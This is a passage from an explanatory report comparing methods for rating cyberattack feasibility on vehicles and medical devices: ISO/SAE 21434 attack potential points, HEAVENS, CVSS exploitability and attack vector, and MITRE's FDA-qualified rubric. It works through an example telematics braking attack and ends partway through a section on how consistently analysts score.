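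Low feasibility and severe impact give a risk value of 3. The standard doesn't set an acceptable value. Breier and Hou consider it common to reduce risks rated 3 or higher, and Lautenbach and colleagues would accept 1 or 2 in most cases. Under either policy, the carmaker has to address the risk to the telematics unit.

If the analysts had expected the attack to take five weeks, elapsed time would have scored 17, for a total of 35. Feasibility would have been very low, the risk value would have been 2, and the carmaker could have retained the risk. Few people can predict the length of an unfamiliar research project to within a week.

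Raising the time estimate from four weeks to five can lower the feasibility rating by two bands, from high to low. An attack that needs only a proficient person, public information, an easy window of opportunity and standard equipment scores 8 at four weeks and 21 at five.

### After somebody publishes a tool

Now suppose a researcher completes the telematics attack and publishes a program that automates it. The car has not changed, but the scores have.

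| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month, 4 | Up to a day, 0 |
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge | Confidential, 7 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 4 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 22, low | 4, high |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 |

Only the window of opportunity keeps its score, because the program doesn't affect when the car is connected. The other points measured the work of discovering the attack, which others don't have to repeat now that the researcher has done it.

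The analyst therefore has to decide whose effort to rate. Breier and Hou compare the first attacker with a "follower", who has the published procedure. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip while it checks whether new software is genuine. The first attacker has to spend months finding the right position and timing, and the attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) even with unlimited access to the car. For a follower with the same access, it scores 11 (high feasibility).

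The result also depends on who the follower is. A car's owner and an analyst who buys a spare part of the same type both have unlimited access. A workshop has the car for hours or days, which brings the follower's score to 15 (medium). A thief who has to remove the part and put it back unnoticed scores 21 (low). Varying the two assumptions produces all four ratings.

Breier and Hou recommend rating physical attacks of this kind for the follower unless there is evidence that the research must be repeated for each car. Cars can stay in use for well over a decade, which is long enough for someone to publish a method. Their advice resembles FDA's rule that a lower rating for a new device should hold for its whole life.

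The objection to this rule is that it gives a design no credit for being hard to research. If the telematics attack would take an expert three years to develop, that matters because perhaps nobody will ever do it. Smart card evaluators avoid choosing between research effort and the effort of repeating an attack by scoring both. According to Breier and Hou, they rate the "identification" of an attack, which includes creating it and showing that it works, separately from its "exploitation" on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. If it did, the telematics attack would have had two scores from the start, 22 for identification and about 4 for exploitation, and the carmaker would have known how much of its protection depended on nobody publishing the attack.

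### From Common Criteria to the car

The smart card evaluators work under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards and digital tachographs. The method for scoring attack potential comes from their handbook, ISO/IEC 18045, now in its fourth edition (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security*, 2026).

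*Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes the Common Criteria as defining attack potential in terms of an adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation", but none of the five factors measures motivation. A laboratory can manage without it because its task is to establish how strong an attacker the product can resist, which does not depend on whether such an attacker exists. Motivation matters more to a carmaker that is deciding which risks to reduce.

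EVITA, whose name stands for "E-safety vehicle intrusion protected applications", adapted the method for vehicles. It converted attack potential into an attack probability class:

| Total | Attack potential required | EVITA class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | 5 |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | 4 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 2 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | 1 |

EVITA derives its "probability" class by reversing the order of the attack potential ratings, on the assumption that people are more likely to succeed at easier attacks. The calculation uses no record of attacks and no estimate of how many people would try, so "probability" is too strong a name for the class.

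ISO/SAE 21434 uses EVITA's thresholds but merges the top two classes into "high", which is why that band is so wide. It also drops the name "probability".

Unlike the standard's example matrix, EVITA's risk calculation includes a rating for "controllability" when an attack threatens safety. Controllability is how well the driver could still avoid an accident, rated from C1, where an average driver could avoid one, to C4, where nobody could. The telematics attack would probably rate near C4, because a driver whose brakes have locked at high speed can do very little to avoid being hit by the car behind.

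### HEAVENS and the case against elapsed time

HEAVENS (Healing Vulnerabilities to Enhance Software Security and Safety), a risk assessment method that several vehicle companies use, starts from the same handbook but leaves out elapsed time. Its developers argue that the time an attack takes follows from the other four factors. An expert with inside knowledge, good access and the right equipment will finish sooner than a layman without them, so scoring time as well would count the same difficulty twice.

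Lautenbach and colleagues revised HEAVENS in 2021 to comply with ISO/SAE 21434. In the new version each factor scores from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack, because users had found the opposite direction confusing. With equal weights, the formula is:

feasibility = (expertise + knowledge + window + equipment) ÷ 12

A result below 0.3 is very low, below 0.6 low, below 0.8 medium, and anything else high. The telematics attack scores 1 for expertise, 1 for knowledge, 2 for the window and 2 for equipment, which gives 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, or low. After the tool appears, the scores are 2, 3, 2 and 3, which give 0.83, or high. HEAVENS therefore gives the same rating as the five-factor method both times, although the two methods sometimes give different ratings.

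HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time, which avoids the sharp jump between four weeks and five but also removes the only factor that distinguishes some first attackers from their followers. In Breier and Hou's electromagnetic pulse example, the follower still needs an expert and the same equipment, and saves only time. HEAVENS would give both attackers the same rating, while the five-factor method puts them at opposite ends of the scale. Time partly depends on the other factors, but it also depends on how much the attacker has to discover, and HEAVENS has no other factor that captures this.

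The revised HEAVENS also splits the window of opportunity into two factors, because analysts who used the original version had long discussions about what the term meant and different groups interpreted it differently. The first factor is the kind of access an attacker needs, from taking a component apart to connecting from anywhere, and the second is how often the target is exposed. The analyst looks up the combination in a table. For instance, a target that an attacker can reach from anywhere, but only sporadically, has a "large" window, the second most favourable level for the attacker. Annex G uses a single scale for both factors.

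HEAVENS also has a stricter risk matrix than the standard's example. Low feasibility combined with severe impact gives a risk value of 4 instead of 3, so the choice of matrix can matter as much as the choice of points.

### What adding the points assumes

The levels of each factor are clearly ordered. For example, an expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker, who is more skilled than a layman. But adding the points also assumes that the steps from layman to proficient, from proficient to expert, and from public to restricted information are equally large, since each is worth 3 points. The standard's example gives no unit in which anyone could check this.

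Röttgermann and colleagues plotted the points and found that some factors rise almost in a straight line while others curve upwards, a pattern they called "somehow diffuse". Elapsed time rises most unevenly, by 1, 3, 13 and then 2 points from one level to the next.

Adding the points could be justified if each point reduced the number of capable attackers by the same proportion and the factors were independent, as the cracked wire and the removed cover were in ISO's example. If one person in ten had the skill and one in ten had the equipment, one in a hundred would then have both, and adding points would correspond to multiplying these fractions. But skill and equipment are not independent, because people who know how to attack chips tend to own the tools for it, so the total would make the attack look harder than it is.

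Adding the scores also lets one kind of difficulty make up for any other. An attack that takes an expert a day scores 6. One that a layman could do in a day with bespoke equipment scores 7, so it counts as slightly harder. Whether it really is harder depends on the attackers. A criminal group with money might find it easier to get the equipment than to recruit the expert.

Within one attack, a lower rating on one factor can also mean a higher rating on another. The telematics attack scores 22 if an expert does it in a month. If a proficient attacker could do it in six months, it would score 17 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 32. The lower score is the relevant one because the carmaker has to worry about whoever finds the attack easiest, but the analyst can use that score only after thinking of the combination that produces it.

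Breier and Hou propose comparing attack paths using only the order of the levels. If one path demands no more than another on any of the five factors, and causes at least the same damage, it is at least as feasible, whatever points the levels are given. In their example, an attacker can read a secret key through a debug port that the maker left open, or work it out by measuring the chip's power consumption. Using the port requires no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment, so the maker should close it before paying for power consumption tests.

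This comparison is sound, but it often cannot rank two attacks, such as the expert's and the layman's, because each is easier on one factor. A company that needs to rank every attack has to decide how much skill is worth how much equipment, and the points at least make that decision explicit. They are best treated as a convention that lets analysts compare their assumptions. The difference between 22 and 24 means little, and a total within a few points of a threshold is worth rechecking.

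### Combining the steps of a path

Most attack paths have several steps, and the company needs one rating for the whole path. When alternative paths lead to the same result, the standard suggests using the most feasible, since an attacker needs only one. Published methods use different rules for successive steps in the same path.

The telematics attack could break down like this:

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
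|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of the telematics unit | One week, 1 | Expert, 6 | Restricted, 3 | Easy, 1 | Specialised, 4 | 15, medium |
| Send braking commands that the car obeys | Three weeks, 4 | Proficient, 3 | Confidential, 7 | Easy, 1 | Standard, 0 | 15, medium |

EVITA rates an attack path by its least feasible step. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) uses the most demanding level of each factor across the steps, so a path that needs an expert for one step and a proficient attacker for another is rated as needing an expert. Unger and colleagues add up the points for all the steps.

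| Rule | Feasibility of the path | Risk value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest feasibility among the steps | Medium | 4 |
| Most demanding level of each factor | 22, low | 3 |
| Sum of all points | 30, very low | 2 |

The same two steps produce three different ratings, and with the last rule the carmaker might leave the braking attack alone.

Adding all the points seems the hardest rule to defend. The expert who took over the unit can also send the commands, so the attacker needs only one expert, but the sum counts two. An analyst can also lower a path's feasibility rating by describing the path in more detail. EVITA's rule has the opposite weakness, since it gives a path with ten moderately difficult steps the same rating as a path with one such step.

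Taking the most demanding level works well for skill, knowledge and equipment, which the attacker keeps from one step to the next, but not for time. Two steps of a month each take two months, which should score 17, but the rule gives 4. The analyst can correct this by adding the durations before looking up the points. In the telematics attack, one week and three weeks make four weeks, so the total stays at 22. Similarly, two steps that require experts in different fields should count as "multiple experts".

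### Targets for feasibility, and the next edition

A TARA can show a carmaker that the telematics attack is too easy, but not how much harder it should be. The joint ISO and SAE working group is addressing this in a supplementary document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475.

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) determines how thoroughly a company should carry out its security work, for example how many kinds of test it runs and how independent the assessor is. The 2021 standard describes four levels in an annex. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reported that the draft had reduced them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced.

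Targeted attack feasibility (TAF), a new concept, is the feasibility rating that a component should have once its security controls are in place. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes it as a way for customers to tell suppliers how strong the controls should be. In the draft that GlobalPlatform described, TAF appeared only in an annex, as information rather than a requirement.

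The document is late. Work began in November 2022, and in December 2025 Wooderson still expected publication in the first quarter of 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025). *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated July 2026, and in October Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication". Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the working group, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is also in development. The 2021 edition and its example points remain current until the second edition appears.

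A carmaker could use TAF to require that the telematics attack be rated very low. That rating requires 25 points, three more than the original 22. The supplier might make the brake controller reject any command without a code computed with a secret key. If the supplier's analysts then judge that an attacker would need six months to get the key, the total rises to 35, which meets the target.

But it has met the target with an estimate, and the analysts have an interest in making that estimate generous. Breier and Hou would give no credit for such resistance until somebody has evaluated it. They consider an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption to recover the secret keys it uses to authenticate safety-relevant messages. If the supplier provides a summary of an evaluation, and it supports an estimate that the attack would take six months of expert work, the attack scores 27, with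 very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. If the supplier only says the chip has countermeasures, they score the attack at 8, with high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

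## Rating by CVSS exploitability and by attack vector

To score the telematics attack by attack potential, the carmaker's analysts had to estimate how many weeks of expert work it would take. The other two methods that ISO/SAE 21434 recommends need less information. The CVSS method uses four multiple-choice answers about the attack, and the attack vector method uses only one of those, how close the attacker has to get. Both give the attack a higher feasibility rating than the "low" it received by attack potential.

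### The exploitability formula

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, the exploitability sub-score, E, is a constant multiplied by four weights:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Options and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
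| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher E means an easier attack, the reverse of attack potential. The maximum is 3.89 and the minimum is 0.12.

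The weights summarise a committee's opinions and are not probabilities, so a weight of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of attempts succeed. According to a passage of FIRST's specification quoted on the website dotat.at, the committee sorted real vulnerabilities into four groups, from low to critical severity. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores matched those groups to within half a point. The committee judged overall severity, which includes the damage, so the fit is weak support for using E by itself.

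### Exploitability and the full score

The number that most people call a CVSS score is the base score. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, it usually equals E plus an impact sub-score, rounded up and capped at 10. (If the attacker can also harm a component outside the vulnerable one's control, which CVSS calls a change of scope, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08.) The three invented vulnerabilities in the infusion pump break down like this:

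| Vulnerability | Exploitability | Impact | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dose from any computer on the network | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Interrupt the infusion briefly from any computer on the network | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| Take over the pump after opening the case | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8 |

Unlike the full score, the exploitability sub-score ranks the three correctly by ease of attack. Impact can add almost 6 points to the full score and exploitability less than 4, so the full score depends more on the damage from an attack than on its difficulty.

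The vehicle standard uses only the CVSS exploitability value (E) because a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) already rates impact separately. This reason appears in the text of Annex G, which Bergler (2023) reproduces in a data model for vehicle security. A device maker working from FDA's 2016 list of CVSS factors could avoid counting impact twice in the same way.

### From sub-score to feasibility rating

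Bergler also reproduces the bands that turn E into a rating:

| Attack feasibility | CVSS exploitability, E |
|---|---|
| High | 2.96 to 3.89 |
| Medium | 2.00 to 2.95 |
| Low | 1.06 to 1.99 |
| Very low | 0.12 to 1.05 |

The bands divide the range from 0.12 to 3.89 into equal quarters, but the possible scores are not spread evenly across it. If the scope does not change, the 48 possible combinations of the four metrics give 1 high rating, 8 medium, 12 low and 27 very low. Only a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction rates high. If the driver also has to tap a link, E falls to 2.84 and the rating to medium, even if anybody could carry out the attack.

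A change of scope can also alter the rating. It raises the weight for low privileges from 0.62 to 0.68 and for high privileges from 0.27 to 0.50, according to the online tool *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator*. A simple network attack that needs an ordinary user's login scores 2.84 (medium) if it affects only the component with the flaw, and 3.11 (high) if it spreads to another. How far the damage spreads has little to do with how easy the attack is, so the exploitability score includes a small part of the impact, which it was supposed to exclude.

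Secondary sources disagree on the top of the attack vector range, as they do on elapsed time. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75, whereas Bergler's reproduction of the annex gives 0.85. The lower figure would put the telematics attack in the wrong band.

### Rating by distance alone

The attack vector method drops the other three metrics and rates an attack path only by the attacker's distance. The definitions of the four distances need some interpretation for vehicles, because CVSS was developed around office computers. Embedded Systems Academy's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for CAN* (2025) adapts the definitions to the controller area network (CAN), the wiring over which many components in a car exchange messages. The table uses its examples and adds the highest E that Breier and Hou calculate for each distance.

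| Attack vector | Example | Rating by distance | Highest possible E | CVSS rating at that E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Over the internet | High | 3.89 | High |
| Adjacent | Over Bluetooth | Medium | 2.84 | Medium |
| Local | Through the user interface of an attached diagnostic unit | Low | 2.52 | Medium |
| Physical | On the CAN wiring or a debug port | Very low | 0.91 | Very low |

In three of the four rows, the attack vector method gives the same rating as CVSS would if everything else favoured the attacker. The exception is a local attack, which CVSS can rate as medium but the attack vector method always rates as low.

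The standard lets a company choose its method according to the phase of development and the information available. Rating by distance is most useful at the concept phase. The carmaker may know that the telematics unit will connect to the mobile phone network, but it hasn't chosen the chip or written the software, so it has no basis for estimating how many weeks of expert work an attack would take. A rating by distance can still show which connections to examine first. Once the design exists, there is little reason to leave what the analysts have learned about it out of the rating.

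### Three ratings for the telematics attack

The attacker reaches the telematics unit over the mobile network, needs no login and doesn't depend on the driver doing anything. Attack complexity takes more thought. Suppose the unit's operating system changes the layout of its memory at random, so that malformed data usually crashes the program without giving the attacker control. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, include defeating this kind of protection among their reasons for choosing high complexity. The sub-score is then:

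8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

That is medium. The mistaken weight of 0.75 would have given 1.96, which is low.

| Method | Result | Feasibility | Risk value with severe impact | Risk value with major impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 22 points | Low | 3 | 2 |
| CVSS exploitability | 2.22 | Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Attack vector | Network | High | 5 | 4 |

The risk values come from the standard's example matrix. The telematics attack has a severe impact, so a carmaker that treats every risk of 3 or more would treat this one under any of the methods. The choice of method would only change its priority. But if the worst impact were major rather than severe, the same carmaker could retain the risk under the attack potential method and would have to reduce it under the other two.

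The CVSS rating is medium rather than high only because of attack complexity. The other three answers already favour the attacker as much as possible, so changing complexity to low would raise E to 3.89 and the rating to high. The attack vector method doesn't use complexity, so the memory protection doesn't affect its rating.

The difference between low and medium comes from time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, which contribute 21 of the 22 points for attack potential. CVSS has no separate metric for any of them. Removing the points for any one of the four would lower the total to between 15 and 18, which would change the rating to medium.

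CVSS deliberately leaves out most of this effort. Coley and Chase tell analysts to ignore how hard it was to discover the vulnerability and work out the steps of the attack. They must assume that the attacker knows the program code, the message formats and any built-in passwords, and can obtain a program that automates the attack. So the confidential message format, which adds 7 points in the other method, does not affect the CVSS score.

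When a researcher publishes a tool for the telematics attack, the attack's rating by attack potential therefore rises from low to high, but its CVSS rating need not change, because CVSS assumed such a tool from the start. CVSS in effect always rates the follower, as Breier and Hou recommend for physical attacks. An analyst might still argue that a tool which gets past the memory protection every time makes the attack complexity low. That would raise the CVSS rating to high as well, so the final rating would depend on whether the analyst rated the complexity low or high.

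These ratings also treat the attack as a single action, although it has two steps. Coley and Chase would score each vulnerability separately, starting from whatever access the attacker already has. Taking over the telematics unit is a network attack with an E of 2.22. Sending the braking commands from that unit, inside the car, is an adjacent attack, which scores 2.84 with low complexity. Both steps are medium, so the path stays medium if the company rates it by its hardest step. The attack vector ratings for the two steps are high and medium, so the same rule would lower the path's attack vector rating from high to medium. A company that rates by attack vector therefore needs to decide whether to measure the attacker's distance from the car or from the brakes.

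### Attacks that need physical access

The two simpler methods rate the telematics attack as easier than attack potential does, but they can rate attacks on hardware as harder than they are. Breier and Hou point out that the low weight for physical access limits E to 0.91, which is below the top of the "very low" band. Both methods therefore rate every physical attack very low, whatever the component and whoever the attacker.

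The clearest example is an open debug port, which an attacker can read with standard programming tools. Under attack potential, this attack takes 4 points of effort, or 13 for a thief with limited time in the car, and both totals rate as high feasibility. With a severe impact, the risk value is 5 under attack potential and 2 under the other methods. The other methods also give a key behind that open port the same rating as a key inside a chip that a laboratory has tested against physical attacks.

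Rating physical attacks as less likely makes some sense when the attacker needs the driver's own car, because most people who might harm a driver never get near it. But if every vehicle of a model contains the same key, an attacker can buy a spare part, read the key at home and use it against other people's cars. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on vehicle components and found that seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. They advise companies that normally use CVSS or attack vector to switch to attack potential for hardware attacks with serious consequences.

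A company can't correct for these differences by moving all its CVSS ratings down one band. That would make the telematics attack's rating match its attack potential rating, but leave the open debug port's rating three bands too low.

### MITRE's questions for medical devices

Steve Christey Coley and Penny Chase wrote their rubric at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, under a contract with FDA. Device makers, hospitals and FDA staff helped develop it. Coley and Chase explain that CVSS was built for company computer systems and does not make analysts consider how clinicians use a device or how its failure could hurt a patient. They kept the CVSS 3.0 formula and replaced each choice in it with a series of questions.

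For the pump that accepts dose commands from anywhere on the hospital network, the exploitability questions work like this:

| Metric | Main questions | Answer for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Can the attacker use a network? Does it run on internet protocols? If not, is it wireless, and is its range more than about 10 feet? | Internet protocols, so network |
| Attack complexity | Can the attacker try at will, without special circumstances? | Yes, so low |
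| Privileges required | Does the device have accounts with different rights, and does the attacker need one? | No, so none |
| User interaction | Does somebody other than the attacker have to act? | No, so none |

E is 3.89. If a nurse had to confirm each new dose on the pump, user interaction would be required and E would fall to 2.84. Coley and Chase give a similar example in which an attacker alters a pump's drug library (its stored list of drugs and settings), but a clinician has to approve the change on the device.

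Several of the rules reflect conditions in hospitals. Analysts ignore firewalls when they choose the attack vector, so a pump on a separate section of the hospital's network still counts as reachable over the network. The hospital can account for the separation in its own adjusted score. Older devices often have no user accounts. A device without accounts always scores "none" for privileges required, because anyone who can reach it can do anything with it.

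Short-range wireless is harder to classify. The rubric treats a link that works within about 10 feet as local, on the presumption that anyone that close to the patient has permission to be there. Coley and Chase accept that the limit is debatable and that better equipment extends an attacker's range. An analyst who applies the rule to an implanted device might therefore underrate an attack from across the street.

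For physical attacks, the analyst also records whether the attacker can use an ordinary interface, such as a touch screen or USB port, or has to break into the case. This would distinguish the pump whose case must be opened with a screwdriver from one with an unlocked screen. But the answer only goes into a longer record, and both pumps get the same attack vector weight of 0.20.

The questions about damage are more closely tied to patients. Analysts consider information that identifies patients, then diagnosis and monitoring, then treatment. Altering treatment data counts as a high impact if it could change, prevent or significantly delay the treatment. Such answers carry a flag that a safety analysis might be necessary. This partly corrects the low impact that CVSS gives a brief interruption.

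If an analyst doesn't know the answer to a question, the rubric uses the option that gives the highest score. Coley and Chase also recommend scoring in a group whose members together know about security, engineering, patient health, hospital routines and IT.

### What FDA accepts the rubric for

In October 2020, FDA qualified the rubric as a medical device development tool, a status that lets manufacturers rely on a method for a stated purpose. FDA announced in *New Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Qualification for Cybersecurity* that it had also recognised CVSS 3.0. The rubric is not FDA guidance, and using it does not show that a company has complied with the law.

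According to FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*, the rubric is intended only for urgent disclosures of vulnerabilities in devices already on sale, and the manufacturer should always publish the individual answers along with the score. MITRE had tried the rubric with four manufacturers, whose products included infusion and insulin pumps, imaging machines, heart implants and dialysis machines. FDA considered the evidence favourable but "relatively 'thin'".

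FDA was much less willing to see the rubric in applications for new devices. Manufacturers had started to submit tables in which they scored a threat, listed a security control and scored the threat again. FDA replied that this only compared the control with doing nothing, and might distract reviewers from whether the whole design was secure enough. It decided to discourage, "for the time being", all reliance on the rubric before a device goes on sale.

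FDA also excluded chained attacks, in which an attacker combines several vulnerabilities, because it knew of no accepted "algebra" for adding up their risks. This exclusion would cover an attack like the one on the telematics unit, which requires two weaknesses. ISO/SAE 21434 applies CVSS exploitability to whole attack paths, so the vehicle industry uses the sub-score in the kind of case where FDA found the evidence insufficient.

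### What CVSS 4.0 changed

FIRST published version 4.0 in November 2023. It keeps the four exploitability metrics and adds a fifth, attack requirements, for conditions that must already exist in the target, such as a component being in diagnostic mode. User interaction now has a middle option for cases where a user has to be present but doesn't need to do anything unusual. Instead of rating scope, the analyst now rates damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems separately. A new supplemental safety metric records whether an attack could injure someone, but it doesn't change the base score.

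CVSS version 4.0 has no exploitability formula, which is the change that matters most for ISO/SAE 21434. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare their severity. A calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it for the exact combination. The final score combines ease of exploitation with damage, so there is no separate exploitability score to which the bands in Annex G can be applied.

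Scores from Embedded Systems Academy illustrate the loss. An attacker with access to a machine's CAN wiring can read, forge and replay messages. The vulnerability scores 5.2 if the messages aren't confidential and 7.0 if they are. In both cases the attack is the same, and its E under version 3.1 would be 0.91.

The new attack requirements metric could have been useful for the telematics attack, which works only while the car is on and connected. It also lets manufacturers easily lower a score. Embedded Systems Academy suggests that a manufacturer might claim attack requirements because the CAN system has to be powered and active, possibly in a special state, which would lower the score from 7.0 to 5.4. Yet by its own definition, there are no attack requirements if the attack works under normal operating conditions. Being powered is normal for a machine in use, so only the special state seems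 to justify the lower score.

Neither sector has updated its endorsed method to CVSS 4.0. FDA qualified the rubric for version 3.0, and Annex G refers to 3.1. *ACTISM* (2024), which presents a method for modelling threats to vehicles, uses 3.1 because the tools and standards its developers work with have adopted it more widely. Breier and Hou still used 3.1 in October 2026. Individual companies can report vulnerabilities with 4.0 scores, as Embedded Systems Academy advises, but a carmaker using 4.0 to rate feasibility would have to write its own conversion table and defend it to an assessor.

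### Rating a design with no known vulnerabilities

The main objection to using CVSS in a TARA is that it scores vulnerabilities, and a design may not have any known ones yet. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* describes the system as capturing the technical characteristics of software, hardware and firmware vulnerabilities. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the life of a score as starting when a vendor issues it. At the concept phase, the carmaker knows only that someone might send malformed data to the telematics unit. It doesn't know whether the unit will mishandle that data, because nobody has written the software yet.

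Practitioners usually rate the threat as if the vulnerability existed. Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel (2023), in *STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles*, started from diagrams of four driver assistance and navigation systems. A software tool generated 199 potential threats from the diagrams and rated their feasibility with CVSS metrics. For the lane-keeping system, they combined ten threats into three attack scenarios and derived five security requirements without a known flaw in a product. They used CVSS 2.0, which has an authentication metric instead of metrics for privileges and user interaction, so the bands in Annex G would not fit their scores.

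Ratings can also be prepared in advance. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) attaches CVSS exploitability ratings to general rules about threats, which analysts can reuse when they build attack trees (diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal). Reusing the rules saves work and should make ratings more uniform, but uniform ratings can hide differences between components. Breier and Hou criticise ThreatSurf, a method that also uses prepared building blocks, for rating the feasibility of extracting software through a hardware attack as very low regardless of how well the maker has protected the component.

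Three of the four exploitability metrics are reasonably easy to judge from a design. A diagram can show which connections a unit has, whether it requires a login and whether a person has to approve an action. Attack complexity depends more on how engineers write and configure the software. The analyst could follow Coley and Chase's rule for unknown answers and assume that complexity is low. For the telematics attack, that gives an exploitability score of 3.89 and a feasibility rating of high, the same rating as the distance method gives. When the carmaker later adds the memory protection and tests it, the analyst has a reason to change complexity to high and feasibility to medium.

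A rating made this way indicates how easy an attack would be if the software contained a suitable flaw, but not how likely such a flaw is. Suppose the carmaker writes the telematics software in a programming language that prevents most memory errors. An attacker might then search for months before finding a usable flaw, if one exists. Attack potential can account for this because elapsed time includes the search, although analysts would have to guess how long the search takes. Analysts using CVSS score exploitability as if the attacker had already found the flaw, so the safer language doesn't change E.

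CVSS is easier to justify when the vulnerability is already public. If a flaw is found in an operating system the carmaker bought, a vulnerability database may well contain its CVSS answers, and the analysts can calculate E in a minute. Röttgermann and colleagues consider the common use of CVSS in such databases the method's advantage. The analysts still have to check the published answers against the car, because a service that anyone can reach over the internet on an office computer may be reachable only through a diagnostic socket in the vehicle. If the attack has low complexity and needs no privileges or user interaction, changing the access route from the internet to the socket would reduce E from 3.89 to 0.91, and the rating from high to very low.

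## Whether the ratings agree with one another and with real attacks

The telematics attack has a feasibility rating of low by attack potential, medium by CVSS and high by attack vector. A carmaker could accept this if such disagreements were rare, or if experience showed which method best matches what attackers do. Evidence on both points is scarce for vehicles and medical devices. It is better for ordinary software, because many more people score its vulnerabilities and attackers exploit enough of them to test the scores.

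### Agreement between the methods

Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci report in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* that Powley (2020) showed the standard's three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. A company that swaps one for another may therefore base its decisions on a misleading rating. In *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434*, they interpret the same work as a case for making the ratings more robust.

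Röttgermann and colleagues compared attack potential with the original version of HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time. They rated all 256 combinations of the four factors that the two methods share, each of which has four levels. Attack potential also requires a score for elapsed time, which they set to half the sum of the other four scores. They reported that the two methods gave the same rating for 189 combinations (74%) and never differed by more than one band, and they concluded that the results are comparable.

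The comparison's design should favour agreement between the methods. They differ only on elapsed time, which adds no information here because it always rises and falls with the other four factors. The comparison therefore leaves out attacks like Breier and Hou's electromagnetic pulse, where the first attacker and a later one who follows differ only in how long they take.

The paper also contradicts itself about the other 67 combinations. Its formula subtracts the HEAVENS rating from the attack potential rating, counting high as 3 and very low as 0. The difference is +1 in 55 combinations, which means HEAVENS gave the lower rating, but the notes beside the figures describe it as giving the higher one. The direction matters because too high a rating wastes money, while too low a rating can leave a real risk untreated. HEAVENS is too low in 5% of the combinations according to the notes and in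 21% according to the formula.

A recount from the point tables that the paper prints supports the notes on the direction, but not the 189 matches:

| Calculation | Same rating | HEAVENS higher | HEAVENS lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures, read by the notes | 189 | 55 | 12 |
| Published figures, read by the formula | 189 | 12 | 55 |
| Recount, elapsed time as half the other scores | 94 | 161 | 1 |
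| Recount, elapsed time always zero | 185 | 29 | 42 |

The paper leaves a few boundaries unclear. For example, a HEAVENS total of 9 appears in both of the lowest bands. Both recounts use whichever readings give more matches. The other readings would reduce the 94 matches to 62.

The telematics attack is one of the mismatches. Its four shared factors score 18 points under attack potential, and the paper's rule adds 9 for elapsed time, giving a total of 27 and a rating of very low feasibility. HEAVENS scores the same factors 2, 2, 1 and 1, and its total of 6 gives medium, two bands higher. HEAVENS so often gives the higher rating because the rule raises every attack potential total by half but leaves the HEAVENS total unchanged. With elapsed time set to zero, the number of matches is close to the published count, which may therefore have come from a different calculation than the one the paper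 describes.

HEAVENS therefore seems to err on the side of caution when a company follows the paper's rule, but the two methods agree in little more than a third of the combinations. That figure gives every combination equal weight, including unlikely ones such as a layman with several pieces of bespoke equipment. A company that wants to show an assessor that HEAVENS gives comparable results would do better to rate its own past attack paths with both methods.

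### Agreement between analysts

Two analysts can also disagree when they use the same method. The best evidence comes from *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 196 people who had been scoring vulnerabilities with some version of CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four real vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The study focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, three metrics that experts had identified as troublesome.

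They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when answers are no more alike than random ones and 1 when they are identical.

| Vulnerability | Question | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
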